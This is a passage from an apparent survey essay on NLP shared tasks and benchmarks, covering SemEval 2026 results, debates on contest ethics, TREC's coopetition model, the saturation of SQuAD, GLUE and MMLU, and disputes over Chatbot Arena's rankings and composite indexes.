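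In AbjadMed, Gleb Shanshin similarly scored a macro-F1 of 0.51 with AraBERT, an Arabic encoder, after extra training on medical text. Inexpensive large language models did substantially worse when he only prompted them.

In Task 7, prompting large models was the main approach. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested knowledge of everyday life in 33 combinations of language and place, with questions such as when people in a region usually have dinner. Local people supplied the answers without using search engines or language models. Systems either wrote a short answer or picked one of four options. Over 140 people registered, and 22 teams made 62 final submissions. (The abstract gives 62 as the number of teams.)

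The organisers forbade any training on the data, so teams mostly competed on how they used existing models. The team king001, which came first on short answers, searched a collection of cultural facts for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-5.2 with the question. K-NLPers, in second place, had three models answer separately and revise each other's answers before a final step chose one. The organisers' baseline, the older GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction, averaged 59.5 percent, the same as king001 and 4.4 points more than K-NLPers. On multiple choice, the best team, GUIR, used step-by-step reasoning, voting and a debate between three models, and scored 94.8 percent compared with the baseline's 92.7.

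All this engineering made little difference to the scores. The scoring method may be part of the reason. A short answer had to match a gold answer exactly, apart from details such as accents and word endings. When GUIR had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the scorer had. There was also a suspicion that test questions or answers had got into a model's training data (contamination). Some teams had perfect scores on questions from mainland China that had been public since 2024, so the main results cover only newly collected data. Because a plain instruction to an older model tied for first place, the ranking gives teams little evidence about which of their ideas worked.

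### Is it still mostly English?

Task 3 covered nine languages, including Tatar, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. Task 7 included Basque, Irish, Hausa, Assamese and many others, and Task 9, on polarization, covered 22. These three tasks can't show whether the share of English-only tasks differs from 63 out of 96, but each covered more languages than all of SemEval's 2019 tasks combined.

Multilingual models are an obvious reason, because they let a team enter a contest in a language that none of its members can read. The average team in Task 3 competed in four or five languages. The research has become multilingual more slowly than the data. Ousidhoum and colleagues noticed that only a few teams concentrated on a small number of languages or built in knowledge of a particular one.

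Some of the data also reflects local language and culture less than the list of languages suggests. For most of the 17 newer datasets in Task 7, the organisers translated questions from English, so a Bulgarian might be asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, though they could answer that the question did not apply. In Task 3, the Tatar and Ukrainian restaurant reviews are machine translations from Russian. Native speakers corrected 45.5 percent of the Tatar items and 35.6 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

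Translation makes the languages easier to compare because the reviews are the same. The best system's typical error was 1.22 points in Russian, 1.19 in Ukrainian and 1.53 in Tatar, so the larger error in Tatar comes from the models or the translation, not from what the customers wrote. Task 7 allows a similar comparison because teams answered questions about the same places in both English and the local language. On questions about Morocco, king001 got 47.8 percent right in English and 32 percent in Arabic. Exact matching is harsher on Arabic because its words take many forms, but that may not explain the whole gap.

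### Training students and building resources

For a neglected language, attracting participants can matter more than the difficulty of the task. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on twenty years of work on Arabic, which in the mid-2000s had hundreds of millions of speakers but almost no public data for researchers. One project, the Qatar Arabic Language Bank, was a large collection of Arabic texts with manual corrections. Zaghouani thinks it mattered mainly because of the shared tasks its makers organised around it in 2014 and 2015, which attracted teams that had no other reason to work on correcting Arabic. Some collaborations that began in contests like these continued for years on unrelated subjects.

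Running a contest also forces people to settle what the problem is. In CheckThat!, a series on fact-checking, annotators disagreed about which claims are worth checking because they had different ideas of what the question meant: whether a claim is important, whether anyone can verify it, or whether a particular audience is likely to believe it. Zaghouani therefore advises organisers to hold a shared task before the definition has settled, because entrants will bring assumptions that the organisers hadn't noticed.

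Students far from the main conferences also gain contacts. Some students in Zaghouani's circle met senior researchers at Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Edinburgh through discussions of evaluation. Other organisers also plan for beginners. Task 3 offered a question session and a writing tutorial for junior researchers, and a 2027 contest on harmful prompts in Bangla supplies a baseline that runs in about eight minutes on free hardware. The contests probably reach well beyond established specialists. SIGLEX, the ACL group to which SemEval belongs, had 562 members in June 2026, according to its *2025Q3 Reports* (2026). Naseem and colleagues report over 1,000 participants for Task 9 alone, though that total probably counts some people more than once.

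Zaghouani writes from experience and has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much people would have used the Arabic collection without the contests. Zaghouani also reports that researchers assumed for years that resources for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, would transfer to the dialects people speak, but they transferred badly. A contest that includes Arabic can therefore leave most everyday Arabic untested.

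Zaghouani's account of his own group, MarsadLab, also supports Wysocki and colleagues' worry. Between 2023 and 2025, the group entered many Arabic shared tasks, partly to train students. It published many papers, but for several of the entries it did much the same thing, training an existing Arabic model further on the new data. A student who does this for eight tasks in a year learns some practical engineering but does not come to understand any one problem well. Zaghouani says that two of the subjects, the readability of Arabic and propaganda in memes, deserved longer study than they got. He still defends shared tasks as training for students, but not as a group's main way of publishing.

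## Does the contest format get in the way of research?

Zaghouani's doubts are about what entrants learn. Other researchers have asked whether competition itself damages the work, by making people secretive or more interested in winning than in the problem. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues raised the question in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, a paper for a workshop in Valencia in April 2017. They drew on studies of other sciences, including one of genetics, where competition for funding and publications had led some researchers to refuse access to their data. Scientists in every field compete for jobs and grants, but in a shared task the research itself is a competition. Parra Escartín and colleagues accused nobody, and as far as they knew, teams had kept to the rules even where organisers simply trusted them to.

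Seven researchers at the University of Groningen replied later that year. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, thought the concerns valid but wanted to know how common the problems were. They went through about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016 at SemEval, CoNLL, WMT, EVALITA and CLEF, and recorded who entered, where each team finished and whether it published a description. To compare contests of different sizes they used a *normalised rank*,

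$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of teams} - 1}$$

which is 0 for first place and 1 for last. Third place out of five gives 0.5.

| Type of team | Entries | Average normalised rank | Average number of teams in the contest | Published a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company members | 732 | 0.52 | 12.1 | 89.5% |
| Some company members | 85 | 0.22 | 8.6 | 95.3% |
| Only company members | 93 | 0.23 | 7.5 | 96.8% |
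| Organisers of the contest | 56 | 0.08 | 3.5 | 98.2% |

The critics also ran an anonymous survey of 30 questions, which they opened on the day of the Valencia workshop and publicised on mailing lists and social media until the end of June. Parra Escartín and colleagues published the results in 2021. Of the 175 people who responded, eight did not know what a shared task was. Among the remaining 167 people, 138 had entered one and 65 had organised one. Most questions had a four-point scale with labels only at the ends and no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side, and several said so in the comments. The lopsided results are therefore more informative than the close ones.

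### Secrecy and unreported failures

A team with a good trick may want to keep it for next year's contest, and can describe its system too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it. Parra Escartín and colleagues thought this could also happen unintentionally, because newcomers copy the vague style of earlier papers. Other groups then waste time reimplementing existing work.

Nissim and colleagues found that about 9 percent of teams had published no description. The true share may be higher, because some organisers, like those of SemEval's 2026 polarization contest, omit teams without a paper from the published results. Company teams, which have the most to protect, published more often than others. But a count of papers doesn't measure how detailed they are, and some survey respondents found industry and government teams especially opaque. Two respondents blamed vague papers on a four-page limit,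 which they said leaves no room for detail.

Contests may still be more open than the research around them. In the panel notes *TREC is 20 years old, Where Now for Evaluation*, Ian Soboroff of NIST argues that people discuss their work in more technical detail at evaluation workshops than at most major search conferences. At SIGIR, the largest of these conferences, people often don't want to say what they will do next until they have published it.

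Failures are another gap in the record. If teams report only what worked, several groups can try the same bad idea without knowing that others have already tried it. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents admitted a tendency to report positive results over negative ones. Nissim and colleagues agreed that this was a problem but saw it in all of science, and thought contests were unusually well placed to fix it because their workshops accept papers about systems that did badly. They wanted organisers to ask every team on a form what had not worked, and reviewers to reject unclear or incomplete papers. Three years later, according to *ACM SIGIR 2020 Non-Trip Report* (2020), an attendee's account of the conference, the search researcher Norbert Fuhr told the audience that journals and conferences needed to accept null results.

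### Teams that withdraw

A team that expects to finish last may prefer to drop out, especially if it will soon have to convince a funding agency that it is excellent. A company may do the same to protect its product's reputation. Nissim and colleagues could not measure this, because teams that withdraw early do not appear in the published results.

Five of the survey's respondents had pulled out of a contest. They blamed the workload, poor documentation, unfinished systems and other commitments, and none mentioned a fear of ranking badly. Five people are too few to settle anything, but other respondents mostly thought a good result was helpful for funding, not crucial.

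Parra Escartín and colleagues suggested publishing only the top half of the ranking to discourage teams from withdrawing. This would make the other problem they raised worse, because most of the failures are in the bottom half. They also suggested publishing every score but leaving out the names of the lower-ranked teams, which avoids this conflict.

### Organisers who enter their own contest

Organisers who enter their own shared task see the data before anyone else. They could train their systems for longer, look at the test set, or choose test items that suit them. But for a little-studied language, the organisers may be among the few people able to enter.

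Nissim and colleagues report that organisers took part in 5.8 percent of shared tasks, mostly very small ones. This seems to be a mistake, and the figure is probably a share of entries, since 56 entries by organisers would be 5.8 percent of the 966 in their table. Six contests with three or four teams each could not have included that many. Even if organisers had supplied every team, 56 entries at 3.5 per contest would mean 16 contests or subtasks, and the real number was probably higher.

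They also suggest that organisers ranked so well because there were few entrants, but that can't be the reason, because a team that finishes in a random position averages 0.5 whether it has two rivals or twenty. (The formula is undefined for a contest with one entrant. If they counted such cases as 0, that would pull the average down.) An average of 0.08 in fields this small means that organisers usually won. The figures don't show whether organisers benefited from early access to the data or had simply worked on the problem for years and faced mostly newcomers.

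Nissim and colleagues would let organisers compete in their own shared tasks as long as both the overview paper and the team's own paper disclose it. The papers in their sample did not always do so. In their survey, 60 percent of respondents leaned towards allowing organisers to compete. Some of those opposed wanted organisers to submit a baseline and stay out of the ranking.

### Unequal resources

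In a 2013 translation contest at WMT, one team used a machine with a terabyte of memory, which other entrants probably did not have. Nissim and colleagues report that using this machine raised the team's score on BLEU, a metric that compares machine translations with human ones, by about 0.8 percent and put the team in first place. In the survey, 81 percent of respondents agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage.

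The company figures fit this. Teams with company members finished on average a little over a fifth of the way down the ranking, while other teams finished around the middle. However, the pattern would look the same if companies withdrew when they expected to do badly. Private testing by companies later became a problem on public leaderboards too. Money has also not always decided the result. LogSigma won several of SemEval's 2026 rankings with fairly small models.

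Nissim and colleagues accepted that contests were unequal and did not think organisers should try hard to change that. They saw competition only as a way to attract people to a problem, and advancing research as the purpose of a contest. Equality is desirable where it doesn't hinder research, but sometimes it does. If organisers ban the best available tools because some teams lack them, nobody finds out what those tools can do.

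### Tuning to the metric

Most entrants want the highest score, but the highest-scoring system may not be the best one to use. Two thirds of survey respondents said they tended to tune their systems to the metric rather than to a real application, and 40 percent said they always did. Several defended this in the comments, saying that they had entered to do well and that some tasks have no obvious application to tune for. This concern is the best supported because respondents were describing their own behavior. How much harm tuning to the metric does depends on how closely the metric matches what users need.

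Parra Escartín and colleagues had also noticed that the best settings from one contest often fail to carry over to the next, even for the same pair of languages, and asked what the field was learning. Nissim and colleagues thought these failures were useful because researchers learn from them that they had fitted their systems too closely to the earlier data. They worried more about tuning combined with secrecy, because outsiders who can't run a system can't discover that it works on only one dataset.

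### A public and a proprietary track

One proposal would replace the division between closed and open tracks. A closed track limits training data, but by 2017 most good systems also depended on components pre-trained on other text. Allowing these components made conditions unequal, and banning them would have excluded most current methods. Closed tracks were already becoming less common.

In the *public track*, which would be the main competition, a team could use any code, data or trained model as long as everyone else could freely obtain it afterwards. A company could still win with data that nobody else had, but its rivals would all have that data the following year. Teams that could not or would not share would enter a secondary *proprietary track*. CoNLL's 2013 contest had a partial version of this rule, admitting only outside resources that were already public. However, a company with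 valuable data would have good reason to avoid the main ranking, which might then no longer include the best system.

Commercial language models have made the distinction harder to apply. Two of SemEval's 2026 winners, Takoyaki and king001, relied on them. Anyone can pay to query such a model, but researchers cannot download it, and its owner may withdraw it. Under the 2017 proposal, both teams would presumably belong in the proprietary track. Teams that trained open models and released the results could enter the public one.

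### The survey's checklist

All 167 survey respondents, organisers or not, answered questions about how to run a contest, and they largely agreed on openness. About 85 percent strongly agreed that organisers should state the metric when they announce the task, and 83 percent that they should release the data afterwards. All but four leaned towards publishing descriptions of every system. 62 percent were satisfied overall with how contests were run.

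Many survey respondents described disorganisation when asked about bad experiences. Organisers had released data late, changed the annotations during training, or switched metrics halfway through. Respondents also complained about teams that did very well and then refused to explain how. The good experiences were mostly about belonging to a community and learning a subject quickly.

Parra Escartín and colleagues used these answers to draw up a checklist of 36 questions for organisers. The questions include whether organisers, annotators or evaluators can take part, whether teams must release their code, and whether a team with a low rank may remain anonymous. The checklist does not prescribe answers, but organisers are supposed to publish theirs on the contest's website and in the overview paper, so that entrants know the terms in advance and later readers can interpret the ranking. An organiser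 could therefore follow the whole checklist and still run a closed and secretive contest, as long as they published those restrictions.

A few people had acted on the 2017 paper before the checklist appeared. The E2E NLG Challenge, a contest on generating text from structured data, let teams in the lower half withdraw their results or hide their names. In WMT's 2020 contest on Inuktitut-English translation, a Canadian team published a statement on how it had kept the roles of organiser and participant separate.

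By 2026 several contests had rules that resembled the proposals, though the rules may not have come from them. OFAI's open-licence rule for extra data was close to the proposed condition for a public track. SemEval's paper guidelines encouraged teams to discuss failures, but writing a paper was still optional.

### Coopetition at TREC

TREC had an answer to some of these worries long before 2017. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who managed the series for many years, calls it a *coopetition*, which she defines in her abstract for *Benchmarking* (Church, Liberman and Kordoni, 2021) as an activity in which competitors cooperate for a common good. In her slides, *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* (Voorhees), she explains that competing can get you a bigger piece of the pie, but cooperation makes the pie bigger.

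The cooperation is partly built into TREC's method of pooling, in which assessors judge documents gathered from all the teams' systems, so every entrant helps to produce the answer key, including those that finish last. Voorhees argues that no single organisation could build a test set of the same quality, because the set would be biased, presumably towards documents that the organisation's own systems could find. She also warns that cooperation may lead a whole research community to adapt to some quirk of the task. Her remedy is to build several test sets and keep changing the task.

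TREC also limits what entrants can gain from winning. Each participating organisation, and anyone else who wants access to the archive of results, must sign an agreement. It prohibits using the results in advertisements or in press releases to national or international media. Websites and local newsletters may mention the results if the claims are accurate and refer readers to the full proceedings. Participants may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests, and any comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance. An organisation that breaks the rules may lose its place in future rounds. TREC's sister contest on video, TRECVID (2011), used the same agreement.

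A TREC result is a poor guide to a product. TREC explains in a statement that a company may enter a research prototype instead of the system it sells, and that a team may deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another. Teams would be less willing to do this if rivals could use their low scores in advertisements. At the panel for TREC's twentieth year, Fred Gey of the University of California, Berkeley, said he valued evaluation campaigns because people could try strange ideas without penalty, though he thought the field had moved away from this slightly.

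TREC's agreement covers publications and publicity but does not mention grant applications. Parra Escartín and colleagues point out that researchers often use contest results to impress funding agencies, so the agreement removes only some of the pressure to win.

### Two contests in 2019

Critics who think rankings have displaced insight have praised TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track for its findings about methods. They fault MRQA, another contest from that year, for giving more prominence to its leaderboard and winners than to its scientific aims.

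The TREC track tested whether neural networks were better at search than older methods that mainly match words. Earlier comparisons had used little data, or data that only one company could see. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, report that 15 groups submitted 75 runs (a run is one system's complete set of rankings). The organisers supplied over 360,000 training queries for each of two tasks, finding documents and finding short passages. They encouraged some participants to submit strong traditional systems, and asked every team what kind of model and outside data it had used. They sorted the runs into 33 that used large pre-trained language models such as BERT, 20 that used other neural networks, and 22 that used only traditional methods.

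On documents, the best run with a language model scored 29.4 percent higher than the best traditional run, and the best of the other neural runs scored 14.8 percent higher. The gaps on passages were 37.4 and 23.7 percent. Craswell and colleagues cautioned that some teams might have practised on an existing public leaderboard for passages, and they wanted more rounds with strong traditional systems before calling the pattern general.

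The track did rank its entrants, in a table that listed runs by score with the groups' names. The comparison of methods depended heavily on one group, IDST, which took the first five places on documents with a top score of 0.726. The best language-model run from any other group scored 0.646, only 15 percent above the best traditional run at 0.561, and some language-model runs scored below that traditional run.

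MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) had an equally scientific purpose. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether a system trained to answer some kinds of question could answer others. They converted 18 existing datasets to one format, in which every answer is a stretch of text from a given passage. Teams trained on six, had development data for another six, and did not know which datasets the last six were. The organisers ranked systems by their average F1 on the 12 datasets not used for training. Ten teams entered, and the best, from Baidu, averaged 72.5, which was 10.7 points above the organisers' baseline.

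The criticism that contests hide failures is a little unfair to the overview paper, which records several. Apple's team tried to create extra training examples by translating text into another language and back, but dropped the idea when it didn't help. A team from Hong Kong replaced one component with a more complicated one and gained nothing. But only six of the ten teams submitted a description, so the organisers had much less to work with than at TREC.

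The design also limited what anyone could learn about transfer between datasets. The questions in the 18 datasets came from crowd workers, exam writers or search logs, and the passages ranged from Wikipedia to film plots. Because every team trained on the same six datasets, nobody could tell whether a low score on the biology textbook, for example, came from its subject, its style of question or its difficulty. The critics suggested repeating the experiment with different training datasets, which would help separate these causes but require every team to retrain its system each time.

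## How did yearly contests turn into permanent leaderboards?

Some teams in TREC's 2019 track may have practised beforehand on a public leaderboard for passage retrieval. The leaderboard had no closing date, so anyone could submit a system at any time and see where it ranked.

Teams in a contest usually don't learn their rivals' final scores until it is over. A team that submits to a permanent leaderboard knows which score it has to beat. It can wait until its system does well enough on the development data, and try again later if it falls short. Each new best score becomes the target for everyone else. A leaderboard usually has no closing workshop, so nobody has the job of comparing all the entries and writing up what worked.

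### SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had one of the first leaderboards that much of the field followed. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text from the article. Teams uploaded their programs, and Stanford ran them on a hidden test set.

Systems got an *exact match* score, which is the share of answers identical to a gold answer, and an F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the gold answer is "Norman conquest" and a system answers "Norman conquest of England", two of its four words are right and it has found both gold words, so its F1 is 67 percent. Rajpurkar and colleagues' fairly simple statistical model had an average F1 of 51.0 percent, compared with 20 percent for a cruder baseline and 86.8 percent for people.

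By November 2016 the best published model had scored 77.8 on SQuAD, according to *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset. SQuAD's makers now put the human score at 90.5, but the NewsQA team used a different method and got 80.7, so the model was either about 13 points behind people or about three. Later work used another pair of human scores, which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives as 82.3 for exact match and 91.2 for F1.

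In January 2018, entries from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score of 82.3 on the SQuAD reading test, and headlines announced that computers could now read better than people. Both entries were still below the human F1 score. By October, Google's language model BERT had passed that too, with 93.2.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A system could do well on SQuAD and be useless for anything else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward systems whose knowledge of language carried over from one task to another. It combined nine existing tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Some tasks had little training data, which favoured systems that had learned something useful elsewhere. The leaderboard averaged each system's results into a single score. The team also wrote diagnostic examples to show which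 kinds of sentence a system got wrong, but these didn't count towards the average.

The best average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at its launch in April 2018 to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance for comparison. Crowd workers given brief instructions and 20 examples of each task averaged 87.1, and were clearly ahead of the models on six of the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman called this estimate conservative because the workers were not experts, and better-trained people would presumably have scored higher.

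Within weeks a model called XLNet scored 88.4 on GLUE. GLUE's creators already had a replacement. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the single average and the public leaderboard but used harder tasks. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score that October, but no model passed that score until January 2021.

The next step was a much broader set of questions. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), from 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Its makers published the answers, so a company didn't have to submit anything to anyone. It could test its own model and print the score in its announcement. (Public answers can also end up in a model's training data.)

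| Benchmark | Published | Early score | Human score | First system above it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | autumn 2018 | just over 2 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | early summer 2019 | just over 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 89.8 | January 2021 | about 1 year 8 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9 | 89.8 (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | just over 3 years |

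These four benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, though researchers still use them to test small models or to compare with old results. Even MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is no longer in the best-known composite index. The human scores were also never very meaningful endpoints. They came from crowd workers on three of the benchmarks and from an estimate on the fourth, and researchers moved to a new test soon after models passed each score, or slightly before.

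### Papers with Code

SQuAD and GLUE each had a team that ran the scoring, but Papers with Code covered all of machine learning without a scoring team. The website started in 2018 as a community project and later belonged to Meta. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) describes how it sorted results by task, dataset and metric, and showed who held the top score for each combination and with what code. At one point the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera, which cites co-creator Robert Stojnic.

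Most of these leaderboards had no organiser. Contributors copied scores from papers, and the site's software also extracted results tables automatically. A dataset could therefore become a permanent contest without anyone planning it. Usually nobody reran the systems, so a score was only as reliable as the paper it came from. But a student could find the state of the art on an obscure problem in a minute, a task that had once required reading through years of proceedings.

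Meta closed the site in July 2025 and redirected its address to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) says the losses include the old benchmark tables and the links between papers and independent code, and that these are not fully recoverable. Coursera says the data is still publicly available. Both may be right, since a saved copy of a leaderboard keeps the old scores but nobody adds new ones.

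The replacements are narrower or much smaller. Hugging Face's own system accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its platform, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones. In May 2026 a member of its open-source team launched a revival of the old site, which had about 3,000 results after its first week. The revival's new features include a button that copies a leaderboard as an image for posting on social media (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*).

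### Ranking chatbots by votes

All these benchmarks depend on a gold standard, but a request for a birthday poem or for advice about a difficult landlord has no single right answer to score against. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by votes instead. Researchers, mostly at Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023. Visitors supply the questions, so there is no fixed test set for a model to memorise.

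A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then votes for one model, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site, which chooses the pairs, reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this keeps people from simply rewarding a brand they like. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English.

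The simplest ranking would be by share of votes won, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Chatbot Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a strength, written $\xi$, and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference in strength between two models. Suppose that model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, that B wins 64 of 100 against C, and that A and C have never been compared. A win rate of 64 percent corresponds to a difference of ln(64/36), or about 0.575. A is therefore about 1.15 stronger than C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76 percent of the votes between them.

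The site rescales these numbers to resemble chess ratings, with 0.575 becoming 100 points. With dozens of models, no set of strengths fits every pair perfectly, so a program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Chatbot Arena first used chess's Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every game. Those adjustments suit players who improve or decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, and Chiang and colleagues found Bradley-Terry better for estimation.

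They also proposed a cautious way to assign ranks. Each model's estimated strength has a margin of error, and a model ranks below another only if its whole range falls below the other's, so several models can share first place. News reports and company announcements usually name only the model with the most points.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

By 2025 Chatbot Arena was probably the most influential ranking of language models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the Arena favoured a few large companies. They used records of two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes language models and had entered some in the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than they should.

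The best-known finding is that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and release only the best. The other scores never appeared. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested. They found none from academic laboratories. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of 27 will partly reflect luck.

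To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of votes, and a 38-point lead means winning about 55 percent. These advantages were small, but they moved a model several places because the ranking was crowded.

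The paper's simulations are less convincing. According to its summary of findings, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, but according to the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. These can't both be right. Either way, the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ.

Developers also learn from the conversations. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every request sent to that model, and more appearances mean more requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of the votes, compared with a maximum of 3.3 percent for Reka, a small company.

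Such data could help a developer because some requests recur. Of the requests Cohere received through Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and had GPT-4o choose the better answers.

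| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at the kind of request people make on the site, but no better at answering exam questions. This suggests that a company with more of the data could gain a lead on this leaderboard that would not show up elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the copies had merely learned to please voters, because practice on real conversations might well make a chatbot more useful without teaching it law or chemistry.

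The last complaint was about the removal of models. Chatbot Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had practically stopped appearing. The share was not much higher for open models (88 to 89 percent) than for proprietary ones (80 percent). Removing models can distort the ranking because the Bradley-Terry method assumes a model's strength stays the same whatever people ask. Requests had shifted over time towards mathematics, programming and languages other than English, and a retired model keeps a score based on the old mixture. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the rest.

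### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena, as the company behind the site is now called, rejected most of this. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. According to Arena, it had tested nine models for Cohere itself since January 2025, counting those that handle images, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena said it sampled the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

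Part of the argument about data was over definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open models and gave its own as 40.9. The lower figure covers only models whose makers publish more than the weights. Adding the 29.7 percent for models with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6 percent, so the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Arena's objection to the training experiment was stronger. The experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests with an AI judge instead of human voters. ArenaHard results closely match the site's rankings for ordinary models, but they might not for a model trained on the site's data.

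Arena said that the simulated gains from private testing came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, falling to zero as new votes arrive after release. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but such random variation is also why a developer gains by entering twice and publishing the higher score.

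New votes remove the luck from a score, but not the advantage of having picked, out of 27 versions, the one that voters on this site like best. Arena sees nothing wrong with this because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, replied that the company had skipped the most interesting point. If developers can test dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished, they have a strong incentive to build models for the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about their progress.

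Something similar had happened a few weeks earlier, in April 2025, when a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The public version lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one voters had seen, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. They released more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers that voters had judged, and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

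The rules have changed since then. In the version dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If a model has been tested anonymously, its score is preliminary until it receives enough new votes, though the rules don't specify how many.

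Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger measures that Arena has not adopted: publishing every private score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a developer test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before testing is complete.

### Composite indexes

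A score that combines several benchmarks stays useful longer, because the tester can replace one benchmark at a time. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company runs each model itself under standard conditions instead of taking submissions from developers. It typically aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release.

The index changes often. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests that companies liked to cite in their marketing. VentureBeat reported that the top models had scored up to 73 on the old version but scored 50 or less on the new one. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed another and gave more weight to tasks that take many steps. Version 5 followed in the autumn. A score of 50 therefore means little without the version number, and nobody can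 use the index to track progress over several years as they could with GLUE.

The Artificial Analysis index now combines nine tests in four categories (office work, programming, science and general knowledge), with each category worth a quarter of the total. In a snapshot by Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for office work, 18.9 for programming, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge, an average of 26.0. A model that was good at science and poor at office work could have the same average, so a buyer who needed one or the other would want to see the separate scores. The index is in English and mostly covers text. The company tests other languages separately, with a small multilingual version of MMLU.

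Some of the tests no longer have a gold standard in the old sense. The largest component for office work gives a model a simulated business project lasting several weeks, with thousands of files. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the results, partly by choosing the better of two submissions. A variant of Bradley-Terry turns those choices into a rating. All three companies have models in the ranking themselves, and Artificial Analysis uses judges from all three to reduce favouritism towards any one family. This seems sensible, though it may not help a developer with no model among the judges.

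Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks making a meaningful test is now harder than raising a score. He considers raising a score expensive, but thinks developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it.

### Product launches and who pays for the tests

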